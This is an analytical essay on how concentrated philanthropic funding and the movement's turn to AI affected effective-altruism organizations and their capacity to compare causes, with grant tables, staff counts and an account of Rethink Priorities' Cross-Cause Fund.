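American tax filings give only a wide range for Open Philanthropy's share of Rethink Priorities' grants. Grantable, a site that compiles the filings, lists $42.5 million in grants to Rethink Priorities from 2020 to 2024, some of it meant for sponsored projects. Good Ventures paid 16% of this directly. Almost half came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds accounts for many donors and appears in the filings in their place. Open Philanthropy has used an account there, so its share could be from 16% to about two-thirds, or more if some of its money also came through other intermediaries.

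Open Philanthropy used to be reluctant to provide more than half of any non-profit's income. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said this was a concern but never a rule. FTX's collapse made it harder to stay below that share, because it removed the only other funder of comparable size.

### Where the grants went

The table compares grants to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with grants to its parent organization and to the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford group that studied how to compare causes. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) lists the largest of these grants.

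| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Institute | February 2023 | $2,506,291 |
| Global Priorities Institute (two grants) | after February 2023 | $3,078,461 |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $2,916,898 |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 |
| Rethink Priorities, including IAPS | no date found | $2,100,000 |
| IAPS | April 2025, for two years | $11,510,081 |

Open Philanthropy intended its $2.1 million grant to Rethink Priorities to fund IAPS as well as research on animal welfare, global health, worldviews, surveys and existential security. The grant looks small for six purposes. An even split would have given each $350,000, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the actual split.

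IAPS received $15.3 million in its own name in 15 months. The 2025 grant alone comes to about $5.76 million a year. That is almost exactly what Rethink Priorities expected to spend in 2025 on its main research departments and core operations together, and seven times what it expected to spend on its Worldview Investigations team. The comparison overstates how much more the funder gave IAPS, since Open Philanthropy also gives Rethink Priorities' departments separate grants and commissions. But it shows how much faster an AI team could grow than one that ranked AI against other causes.

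The AI team already existed when this money arrived, and Rethink Priorities had relaunched it as IAPS before the first grant in the institute's name. Rethink Priorities spent about $2.6 million on AI in 2023, or 23% of its total spending of about $11.4 million, so the January 2024 grant was about enough to keep the existing team going for a year. The large expansion came later. An earlier funding decision may have mattered more. Rethink Priorities has credited EA Funds and Open Philanthropy with trusting it to open entire new departments, and gave AI governance as its example. The funders thus helped to found the team, although the staff chose to give it a separate identity.

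IAPS can move a grant for its "general support" from chips to cybersecurity, but its parent, Rethink Priorities, can't use the money for other research, such as comparing work on chips with malaria nets. According to Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), donors restricted $16.5 million of the $18.0 million they contributed in 2024, including money for sponsored projects. At the end of that year, the charity held $1.5 million earmarked for AI governance and strategy and $0.4 million for worldview investigations.

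Other funders have done little to balance Open Philanthropy's influence on IAPS. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2026) records a 2025 grant of $572,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $300,000 in matching funds. That is about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy's grant provides each year. Tallinn also cares about AI risk, so a larger grant from his fund would have made IAPS less dependent on one donor but given it no more reason to study other causes.

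Open Philanthropy's grants to the Global Priorities Institute count against the view that the funder deprived comparative research of money. Three months after FTX collapsed, it gave £2,065,000 expressly to support an institute doing "foundational cause prioritization research", and it later added £2,395,000. Together the grants were worth about $5.6 million, more than IAPS received in 2024. Open Philanthropy recorded them as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, so the same side of the organization funded both AI policy and philosophers who might have questioned the emphasis on AI.

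Rethink Priorities had more trouble raising money for similar work. In late 2023 Wildeford wrote that its research on how to weigh the interests of different animals, and its model for comparing causes, had depended on individual donors and unrestricted money. He was asking for $200,000 to extend the model and warned that a lot of this work might not happen otherwise. He argued that such research helps many people a little, so no single client values it enough to pay for all of it. If so, the work would be as hard to fund with ten large funders as with one, even if none of them were biased towards AI.

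Grant data for the whole movement don't show money simply moving from other causes to AI either. Jacco, a forum user who updated the movement's funding figures in 2025, first reported that funding had declined steadily since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders. A commenter calculated from the original data that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% in global health, 13% in long-term and catastrophic risks, and 23% in animal welfare.

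Jacco then looked at Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks and found that funding for AI had risen while funding for other risks had stayed about the same. Another commenter doubted this because several groups studying other catastrophes had shrunk, including ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war. Jacco's breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy, whose database may have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, so the breakdown can't show whether AI crowded out the smaller risks.

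### What happened when Good Ventures stopped paying

If concentrated funding explains the shifts, work on a subject should also shrink when the main funder loses interest in it. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes and by default add no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that its leaders had taken on more subjects than they had time for, and that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

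Some of the work the foundation dropped was on AI, so it was not making the cuts to make room for AI. It also stopped supporting work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and decided not to start funding research on whether digital minds matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Rethink Priorities specialized in all three areas.

Rethink Priorities continued with all of these subjects, which suggests that restricted grants from the largest funder did not decide what it studied. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, and other donors gave money earmarked for invertebrates. The Worldview Investigations team built its model for assessing consciousness in AI systems during 2025, although Good Ventures did not become open to funding such work until October of that year. Good Ventures also became willing then to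 consider some right-of-centre work on AI policy and some macrostrategy, which is Forethought's field.

This is good evidence that staff can stay interested in a topic after a funder cuts support for it, but weaker evidence about how much of the work continued. Rethink Priorities still had to find another funder who cared about insects, and a supporter of the research worried that nobody had committed long-term funding. Lists of publications also leave out any studies that the staff never began because of the cut.

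Berger apologized to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take up some of the work it was leaving.

### Testing the rival explanations

At least four explanations besides concentrated funding could account for the shifts. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each of them in the six cases. "Strong" means that leaders gave the reason or that the order of events clearly supports it, and "weak" means there is little sign of it.

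| Case | Early sign of interest in AI | Shorter AI timelines | Staff preferences | Demand from governments | Loss of FTX money | Funder pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities and IAPS | AI team narrows its work, spring 2023 | some | strong | strong | weak | some |
| 80,000 Hours | AI tops its ranking, 2016 | strong | strong | weak | weak | some |
| Forethought | New team starts, mid-2024 | strong | strong | weak | unclear | weak |
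| Coefficient Giving | AI grants begin, 2015 | some | strong | some | strong | its main donor has the final say |
| EA Funds | Mostly AI grants by about 2020 | weak | strong | weak | weak | some |
| Longview and Founders Pledge | Longview funds EU AI policy, 2024 | unclear | some | some | some | strong, from clients |

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI can't explain the timing by itself, because the funder had been making AI grants since 2015 and most of the organizations did not change direction until eight or more years later. The explanation must also include something that changed after 2022, such as forecasts, government interest or the funder's budget for AI.

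80,000 Hours was clearly interested in AI before Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) began funding it. It put AI at the top of its ranking in 2016, and the first year in which it lists a donation from Coefficient Giving is 2017. It depended heavily on that one donor, which lists all 13 of its grants to the organization under building capacity for global catastrophic risks. However, its leaders explained the 2025 decision by the chance of AGI by 2030.

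The money may still have made the narrower strategy easier to choose. The grants with 2023 in their titles total $15.9 million, compared with $4.3 million for 2022, so 80,000 Hours was already expanding with grants from a catastrophic-risk programme when it decided to narrow its work. Four of the 13 grants, worth $10.6 million, paid for marketing. The leaders had little reason to fear losing their largest donor by focusing on AI, but they could not have been sure that the programme would keep paying if they spent more on global health advice.

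Rethink Priorities also depended on Open Philanthropy, but its core organization stayed broad. This is consistent with the funding hypothesis because Open Philanthropy also had large programmes for animals and global health, and commissioned research for them. In late 2025 it offered to match up to $400,000 in unrestricted donations to Rethink Priorities' global health work, as Davis and colleagues announced. If funding explains the shifts, an organization funded by the catastrophic-risk division should become narrower, while one funded by several divisions should stay broad. 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities both fit that pattern, although two cases can't establish it.

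Demand from governments explains more of IAPS's shift than concentrated funding does. The team had already turned towards advising officials by June 2023, before the first grant in the institute's name. The funder's money then let the institute meet much more of this demand.

Forethought fits the funding hypothesis worst. Good Ventures declined to fund it directly, yet it works almost entirely on AI and the long-run future. Its founders were interested in these subjects long before they started it. Still, Forethought has ties to the same circle of donors. Manifund notes that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated Forethought and recommended it to people in their networks. Coefficient Giving can therefore help Forethought without giving it money from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor.

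Concentrated funding doesn't explain the Long-Term Future Fund's focus on AI well either. The fund favoured AI for years before it closed, and by late 2024 Open Philanthropy had moved away from giving it money to regrant. The Transformative AI Fund is a better example of plans that depend on expected money, since its case for small grants now rests partly on future AI fortunes.

Coefficient Giving is itself a funder, so it can't have shifted to follow its own money, but its main donor showed in 2024 that it could overrule the staff's interests. The Next Web reports that Berger joined more than a decade ago to work on global public health and was initially sceptical of the focus on AI, but now thinks the early bets have aged well. His change of mind supports the view that beliefs explain the shift, though his colleagues and the organization's grants must have influenced him.

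Client demand explains the broad portfolio of Founders Pledge, an adviser, better than the other reasons do. It may also explain the narrower portfolio of Longview, another adviser, but Longview doesn't publish what its clients ask for.

No organization said in its announcement that a funder had asked for the change, but this is weak evidence that none did, since a charity would rarely admit it. When Rethink Priorities' staff talked about funders' influence, they described tighter funding for other work more than pressure to do AI research. Wildeford warned in 2023 that the global health team might not survive in its existing form because funders were moving away from that field, and that Open Philanthropy might give less for animal work. Both teams were still operating in late 2025, so the effect was less severe than he feared.

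The cases suggest that concentrated funding had more effect on how large the AI work became than on who decided to do it. The evidence for this effect is strongest where new projects are founded. Kairos, which trains people for AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and plans to use some of it to start new organizations. No organization that compares causes has received anything close to that amount. Several more grants of this size would shift the balance of the field toward AI even if every older organization kept its present agenda.

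### What the timing can't separate

All five proposed causes became stronger within about a year of FTX's collapse, so the timing of each organization's shift can't show how much each cause contributed. It can rule out a few explanations, such as the idea that money from Coefficient Giving made 80,000 Hours rank AI first.

The explanations also affect each other. The loss of FTX money made grantees more dependent on Open Philanthropy and also led Open Philanthropy's staff to spend more on catastrophic risks. A grantee that turned to AI in 2023 could easily have done so because of both FTX's collapse and funder pressure.

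Selection could also explain why funders and their grantees agree. Funders look for people who already share their view of what matters, so agreement would be common even if no grantee ever changed its mind for money. People who disagreed may have left for other fields or never applied. A public grants database doesn't record them or the proposals that researchers decided weren't worth writing.

Private documents would help more than another list of grants. Rejected applications would show which comparative projects people tried to start, and board papers might show whether leaders discussed a donor's reaction before or after settling on a strategy. A funder could also run an experiment by giving some grantees, chosen at random, five years of unrestricted money, keeping the others on yearly renewals, and seeing whether their agendas diverged. The result would be noisy with so few organizations,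 but it would be better evidence than anything available now.

### The new money from AI companies

The movement may soon depend much less on Good Ventures. Ransohoff (2026) argued in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable assets would soon become available to spend. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches its employees' donations generously.

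Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* reproduces the rest of the calculation:

- Anthropic's founders own perhaps 13% of a company valued at $900 billion. Four-fifths of that is about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees might have about $60 billion set aside for charity. An older estimate was $20 billion to $40 billion, but the company was then worth $350 billion.
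- With the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion, the total is $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of it each year, they will give $37 billion.

Ransohoff's full range is $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Even the low end is about 18 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. The high end would require either much higher share prices or donors who spend more than a quarter of the $370 billion each year. Donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25% a year on average, but foundations pay out only 5% to 9%.

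The estimate could be far too high. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that rich people gave only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year during earlier waves of new wealth, despite public efforts to get them to give more. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the OpenAI Foundation's shares already belong to a non-profit and the founders have publicly pledged to give. Asterisk also says Ransohoff's figure could be far too low. Even at the lower rate, giving would be roughly two or three times Coefficient Giving's expected spending for 2026, though most of it might go to hospitals, universities and other causes that effective altruists don't prioritize.

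More donors would reduce each one's influence and give rejected applicants somewhere else to apply. By Ransohoff's figures, however, the OpenAI Foundation would hold nearly 60% of the new assets, and all of those assets would come from shares in two companies. Jacob Trefethen's move from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation suggests that the advisers would also come from a small circle, even though the movement that Coefficient Giving funds has sometimes clashed with OpenAI's vision for AI (Fortune, 2026).

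Donors with most of their wealth in AI companies would have a much larger conflict of interest than Good Ventures has had. Suppose a think tank gets most of its budget from Anthropic's founders, and its researchers conclude that governments should limit how fast companies train new models. If governments agree, Anthropic's shares will probably fall and the founders will have less to give away. They might support the research anyway, and some have presumably pledged their money because they worry about AI. But the think tank's director would know that this recommendation could put funding for next year's salaries at risk, while one that hurt a competitor would not.

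One advantage of the link to share prices is that if AI advances quickly, the companies will probably be worth more, and donors will have more money when there is most to do about the risks. If AI disappoints, there will be less money but also less need for it. Global health doesn't benefit in this way, because the need to prevent and treat diseases like malaria won't fall with AI shares. That is an argument for spending some of the money on health early, as Coefficient Giving is doing.

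Berger thinks philanthropy should pay for AI safeguards while governments catch up. He told Smith that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". Grants from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders will be harder to describe as independent of the companies, particularly if they come to pay for most of the outside experts. IAPS's ban on for-profit money, for example, would not cover these grants, because the foundation is a non-profit and the founders are individual donors. But IAPS also says on its governance page that it won't accept funding it believes might compromise its independence, so it would have to decide whether these grants might do so.

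## How much capacity to compare causes remained

Grant records show which organizations had the money to compare causes, but not how many people did so. The best public figures come from Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team, which estimated in early 2025 that ten organizations had about 23.5 full-time staff comparing causes, or projects from different causes. Most of them worked at an Oxford institute that closed in July 2025.

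### The staff count of 2025

*Doing Prioritization Better* measured staff time in full-time equivalents (FTEs) and split each organization's research time between within-cause, cause and cross-cause prioritization. The figures, most of which are for March 2025, are based on the organizations' staff pages and brief conversations with several of the organizations.

Organizations that work on a single cause were easy to classify. GiveWell listed 39 researchers, and the team counted all of them as within-cause because GiveWell covers only global health. Animal Charity Evaluators had about 16 employees, and the team excluded four who ran operations. For GovAI, the team counted 22 research staff, 15% of the time of 20 affiliates, and about seven full-time equivalents of visiting fellows.

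Estimates for the broader organizations involved more guesswork. The team divided their own 4.9 FTEs roughly 60/40 between cross-cause and cause prioritization, and added a small part of Rethink Priorities' survey work to the cross-cause figure. They counted 59 FTEs at Open Philanthropy as within-cause, 45 of them grantmakers, and estimated that leaders and others spent 1.5 FTEs comparing causes. They assigned Longview 0.05 FTE, or about one working day a month, for occasional discussions of how to divide money between AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk.

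80,000 Hours was the hardest organization to classify. Before its turn to AI, it had about three FTEs on cause prioritization, one on cross-cause prioritization and one on within-cause work. The team counted all five as within-cause because 80,000 Hours had just announced a focus on AI.

| Organization | Within-cause | Cause | Cross-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
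| GovAI | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities, including IAPS | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| EA Funds | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 198 | 19.5 | 4 |
| Share | 89% | 9% | 2% |

### How much the judgement calls matter

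The team described the estimates as rough, and some of their choices affect the result much more than others.

They counted nearly all the research staff at GovAI and 15 FTEs at IAPS, although they acknowledged that prioritization is only part of what IAPS does. An analyst who works out how to enforce chip export controls is doing research, but may spend little time ranking projects. Excluding those 47 FTEs only raises the share of staff time spent comparing causes, or projects across causes, from 10.6% to 13.4%.

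The classification of the Global Priorities Institute matters far more, because the institute supplied 16.4 of the 23.5 comparative FTEs. The team put most of the institute's work under cause prioritization, but explained that the institute studied questions anyone comparing causes or interventions would have to answer, and generally did not compare particular ones itself. If only direct comparisons are counted, the ten organizations had about seven comparative FTEs even before the institute closed.

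The team also chose the ten organizations as examples and left out others, such as Founders Pledge. Including Founders Pledge would probably lower the comparative share, since most of its researchers seem to specialize in one field. The figures also exclude individuals who compare causes when they choose a career or a charity. The team thought such informal judgements might make up most of the movement's cause prioritization.

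The authors had an interest in finding a shortage. They concluded that the movement "may well be radically misallocating its prioritization efforts", and later the same year they asked donors for $825,000 to expand their own cross-cause work. But they also counted much of the Global Priorities Institute's philosophy as cause prioritization, which they would probably not have done if they had wanted to exaggerate the shortage.

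### How finely to divide causes

A commenter raised the more basic objection that the split depends on where one draws the lines between causes. A researcher who compares farmed animals with wild animals is doing within-cause work if animal welfare counts as one cause, but cause prioritization if farmed and wild animal welfare count as two.

Much of the recent writing on AI raises the same problem. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill argued that effective altruists should take up several more cause areas, including the welfare of AI systems and the risk of AI-enabled coups. Ranking those problems would count as comparing causes under MacAskill's list, but as work within a single cause under the team's.

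One author replied that a finer division would change less than it seems to, because people who compare plant-based meat with campaigns against cages still aren't comparing either one with nuclear security. The commenter objected that, by the same argument, choosing between present and future people wouldn't count as cause prioritization, since both fall under human welfare, yet everyone calls it that. The author acknowledged a real tension but said that a movement that compared only vertebrates with invertebrates would, in an important sense, have given up on cause prioritization.

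The commenter also suggested that narrow comparisons could add up to a broad one. If one researcher finds that farmed animals should come before people alive today, and another finds that wild animals should come before farmed ones, then wild animals should come before people alive today. The author thought this would rarely work in practice. Many researchers never estimate cost-effectiveness, and the units and standards of evidence differ between fields among those who do. A ranking of wild animals over farmed animals also can't be combined with a ranking of AI over pandemics, because the two have no cause in common.

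Open Philanthropy's staff show how much the total could depend on the definition. The team counted 12 people there as within-cause staff, seven of whom compared problems within global health and five within catastrophic risks. Counting them as comparing causes instead would raise the comparative total from 23.5 FTEs to 35.5. For tracking the turn to AI, though, the author's reply is convincing, because none of the 12 was employed to find out whether AI should get more money than malaria or factory farming, which is the comparison that the pivots put at risk. The commenter eventually agreed that the result was probably robust but wanted to see it redone with about 15 causes, which nobody appears to have done.

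### From 27 to seven

The table allows an estimate of the effects of two later changes. The first row below restores 80,000 Hours' four comparative FTEs, the second uses the team's published figures, and the third removes the Global Priorities Institute.

| Situation | Comparative FTEs | All prioritization FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 80,000 Hours' turn to AI | 27.5 | 222 | 12.4% |
| After it | 23.5 | 222 | 10.6% |
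| After the Global Priorities Institute closed | 7 | 201 | 3.5% |

Measured capacity to compare causes fell by about 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Roughly 80% of that loss came from the closure of one academic institute, and the other 20% came from 80,000 Hours' turn to AI. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund barely affects the total because the team had already counted nearly all of EA Funds as within-cause. By this measure, the pivots reduced comparative research only slightly, because the organizations that pivoted had employed few people to do it.

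This recount starts too late to show the whole period, and nobody published a comparable count for 2022. By the time the team made its count, the Forethought Foundation had closed, Open Philanthropy had lost several of its best-known researchers, and 80,000 Hours had lost one of the people who ranked problems. But some teams may have grown between 2022 and 2025, so the 2022 total could have been higher or lower than 27.5.

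The recount also measures jobs rather than research. A philosopher who moves from a closed institute to a university department may keep writing about the same questions, but with more teaching and less time for them.

Of the seven remaining FTEs, 5.2 were at Rethink Priorities. That figure may now be too high, since half of the achievements its Worldview Investigations team listed for 2025 concerned AI. If work on digital minds and similar subjects takes up half of the team's time, the total falls to about 4.6.

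### How many people the work needs

A sensible movement might employ many more people to work within causes than to compare them. Once someone has made a good estimate of how much a hen's suffering matters relative to a person's, every donor can use it. Researchers who compare causes also need figures from specialists, such as GiveWell's estimates of what it costs to save a life.

The Rethink Priorities team listed conditions that would favour comparing causes over comparing projects within a cause, or the reverse, but did not propose a target. If the best project in each cause does twice as much good per dollar as the average one, and the best cause does 50 times as much as the worst, a donor in the wrong cause would do far more good by switching causes than by finding a better project within it. If the two ratios were swapped, most of the value would come from choosing well between projects.

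The team also thought that quick surveys of causes become more valuable when technology is changing the world fast, because old rankings go out of date. By that reasoning, the arrival of advanced AI was a reason to hire more people to compare causes. High confidence in a single moral view is a reason not to, since someone who is sure which cause matters most has little use for further comparison.

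One commenter, who did not oppose cross-cause comparisons, pointed out that they involve far more uncertainty than comparisons within a cause, and so appeal less to people averse to uncertainty. For example, if a hen's interests count for somewhere between 0.01 and 0.9 of a person's, a campaign that helps twice as many hens as another at the same cost is better anywhere in that range, because the weight cancels out. But a comparison between either campaign and malaria nets can vary by a factor of 90. The team replied that focusing on one cause doesn't remove the uncertainty, and that a donor who could support either still has to choose. Both points are correct, but they don't show that more researchers would narrow the range.

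A stronger reason for concern is that the remaining work depends heavily on one team. If Rethink Priorities' researchers make a mistake about how to weigh animals against people, hardly anyone else has the time to find it or is employed to look for it. The work could also nearly disappear if a few donors lost interest.

### What the Global Priorities Institute did

The Global Priorities Institute brought philosophers, economists and psychologists together at Oxford to study "deeply unresolved questions" that matter to people trying to do the most good. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Global Priorities Institute*.

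Its research could change a comparison between causes without mentioning any charity. One of its philosophers, David Thorstad, published a paper in 2023 called *High Risk, Low Reward*, which questioned the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction has astronomical value. In the simplest version of the argument, the chance of extinction is the same in every century (*r*), and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount (*v*). Adding up the centuries gives:

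expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

In this model, the future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the future's value to 4.1 centuries. If the risk is 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that to 99.1. The project is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. Believing that the risk is very high doesn't make the project more valuable, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter future to protect.

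The answer is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is worth about 1,000 centuries, so cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20 centuries, or 200 times as much as before. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets on these grounds therefore needs to know how much the risk will fall, if at all, after advanced AI arrives. Few charities would pay anyone to study that question, and an organization that has already settled on AI has little reason to look for an answer that might count against its choice.

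The institute published both sides of this dispute. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, had written *The Case for Strong Longtermism* with MacAskill, which defends the kind of view Thorstad challenged. Other papers dealt with tiny chances of enormous benefits, how to act when moral theories conflict, and how to estimate a policy's long-term effects without waiting for them.

The institute was also trying to build an academic field. It held 20 workshops, ran summer fellowships for early-career researchers, and employed aspiring economists who went on to places such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Like the rest of the movement, it had become interested in AI. About a fifth of the works on its final publication list are under headings about AI or digital minds, including several papers on designing AI agents that don't resist being shut down.

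### The closure in July 2025

The institute closed at the end of July 2025. It said that a community of researchers would continue many parts of its work. Its farewell page included no reason for the closure, and there seems to be no fuller public explanation.

The evidence that the institute closed for lack of money is weak. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, continued to give it grants from 2023 onward, after FTX collapsed. Those grants don't show whether any funder was willing to pay for the years after 2025, or whether the university or the institute's leaders wanted it to continue.

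The Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford centre with links to effective altruism, also closed, in April 2024. The reason for that closure is partly public. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the institute's statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The fact that both centres belonged to Oxford isn't evidence that they closed for the same reason.

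Without an explanation, it is unclear whether the largest single loss of comparative research resulted from the turn to AI. Funders and researchers who expected AGI by 2030 might have had less patience for philosophy papers that take years to publish, but nobody involved appears to have said so publicly.

### A smaller group in London

The closest successor is a new Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE). Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who worked at the Oxford institute, leads it. LSE describes the group's purpose as philosophical research that helps people and institutions decide how to allocate resources.

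In autumn 2026 the group was recruiting two postdoctoral researchers, each funded for four years. It wanted people who could work on identifying the world's most pressing problems and choosing between them, according to LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*. Being able to research transformative AI is "desirable but not essential", so the group is not limiting itself to the subject that most of the movement's new researchers now study. The postdocs will help set the agenda and must spend at least half their time on it.

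Applications closed on 15 November, and the ideal starting date is September 2027, more than two years after the Oxford institute closed. The group will add three FTEs if all three researchers spend all their time on its questions, or two if the postdocs spend only the required half. By the 2025 method, that would raise the total from seven to nine or ten, compared with the 16.4 that Oxford lost. Four years of funding is an advantage, however, because Rethink Priorities has to raise donations each year for most of its comparative work.

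Some of the people who left Oxford are still working on these questions. Mogensen's group planned its first workshop for 16 and 17 December 2026. The speakers listed in PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* include Greaves, who is still at Oxford, and Christian Tarsney, now at the University of Toronto. They were to discuss transformative AI, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and basic questions about setting priorities. The Oxford workshops had covered much the same topics. A head count of ten organizations leaves out the work these philosophers do in their new posts, so the true loss is smaller than 16.4 FTEs, though nobody has measured by how much.

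Other recruitment in 2026 did less to replace the institute. Coefficient Giving's Cause Prioritization Team was hiring, but it compares problems within global health and wellbeing. Rethink Priorities had opened its Cross-Cause Fund, which creates a practical need to compare causes, and planned to expand its worldview team in 2027, but had not said how many of the new staff would do this work. It doesn't appear to have updated its count either, so any total for late 2026 is a guess. A reasonable guess is seven or eight FTEs, with a few more expected in 2027.

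### Support among effective altruists

Comparative research has also become somewhat less popular within the movement. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* lists it second only to global poverty among the causes that respondents rated most highly. By 2024 it was no longer in the top four, which were AI risks, global health and poverty, biosecurity and animal welfare.

In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses from people who rated each cause on a five-point scale, from giving it no resources to making it the top priority. Support for cause prioritization research rose between 2018 and 2020, then fell between 2020 and 2024. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that this support was at its lowest in 2024. Pedersen and Moss make that claim only about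 mental health and climate change, so the fall is better established than the record low.

The fall doesn't mean members had turned against comparing causes. Ratings for climate change, mental health and nuclear security followed the same pattern, and Pedersen and Moss suggested the 2020 peak partly reflected how much money the movement had then. At least half the respondents still thought every cause on the list, including this one, deserved significant resources. Committed members rated AI much higher than less engaged members did, but the two groups rated this research about the same.

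Interest had already fallen before 80,000 Hours announced its turn to AI and before the Oxford institute closed, so neither event can have caused the decline. The decline may also matter for funding, because Rethink Priorities has relied on individual donors for much of this research. If those donors resemble the survey's respondents, the research was losing support among the people who paid for it.

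### The Centre for Effective Altruism's plans for 2027

The Centre for Effective Altruism could add capacity to compare causes, because it has money and staff and doesn't have to favour one cause. Its chief executive reported in *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach, 2026) that it grew from 42 to 66 core staff during 2025 and spent $21.8 million on operations. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026 was to enlarge the movement, improve its reputation and find more funders. The number of people engaging with its programmes rose 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. Zach promised more ambitious growth targets from 2027 but did not mention research on what the larger movement should work on.

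Over the same period the Centre cut the EA Forum's staff from about five FTEs to about two in 2025, and to little more than 1.5 in 2026. Hilton's 2020 complaint about missing research and Rethink Priorities' count both appeared on the Forum. Its outgoing head, who was leaving for a job at 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that recruiting people to put effective altruism into practice makes sense if the other half of the project, working out how to do the most good, is healthy, but was not convinced that it was.

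The same post gives the main evidence of a change. After recent conversations at the Centre, the outgoing head expected its strategy from 2027 onward to start covering that other half. This is one departing employee's expectation, and the Centre does not appear to have published the new strategy by early December 2026. According to the post, the Centre would try to make sure that somebody kept asking the question, and perhaps asked it better, but would not do the research itself.

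This matters particularly to the Centre because its "principles-first" approach promotes the movement's way of choosing between problems instead of any one problem. MacAskill welcomed that approach but worried that it could become an excuse for keeping the existing list of causes. An organization can hardly avoid that if it tells newcomers to compare causes while almost nobody is employed to compare them.

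Hiring more of these researchers would cost little relative to the Centre's spending. The Worldview Investigations team spent about $825,000 in 2025 and had 4.9 FTEs that March, or roughly $170,000 per person before shared overheads. At that rate, five more researchers would cost about $840,000 a year, or 4% of the Centre's 2025 operating spending, and would add about 70% to the seven FTEs left after the recount.

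## Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund and its model

Rethink Priorities has gone further than the Centre for Effective Altruism by turning its own comparisons between causes into a fund. The Cross-Cause Fund, which opened on 20 May 2026, pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, using a public model that scores them all on one scale. It is the main attempt since the pivots to rebuild cross-cause prioritization, which took up only 2% of the staff time that Rethink Priorities counted in 2025.

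Funders usually divide their money among causes, then look for good projects within each one. In its launch announcement, Rethink Priorities (2026) argued that this makes a project's funding depend too much on people's general impression of its cause. Each cause's share can also go out of date, because funders take the best opportunities first, leaving weaker ones.

The fund charges no fees and accepts donations of any size. Donors who disagree with the staff's assumptions can enter their own in the Donor Compass, a free online quiz with four main questions and an advanced mode that shows every input. Anyone giving the fund more than $500,000 can submit their quiz result as a preferred split.

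The model builds on three earlier projects. The Moral Weight Project compared how much welfare members of different species are capable of, which lets researchers convert a hen's suffering into human terms. CURVE, a series of studies, examined how a donor's attitude to risk changes the ranking of causes, and came with an earlier cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. CRAFT, another series, produced the moral parliament and a Portfolio Builder for dividing a budget.

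### What the model estimates for each fund

The staff wanted at least one fund from each of the three main causes. They also looked for good grantmaking, enough data to estimate results, and relevance to the decisions early users would face. The charity left out political giving because American law bars it from supporting political candidates. The list had eight funds at launch.

| Cause | Funds | What the model counts |
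|---|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell's All Grants Fund, Lead Exposure Action Fund | Years of life saved, years of illness or disability averted, one-year doublings of income |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund's general farm animal and cage-free funds | Years of suffering avoided, by species |
| Catastrophic risks | Longview's Frontier AI and Nuclear Weapons Policy funds, Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | Expected years of life saved |

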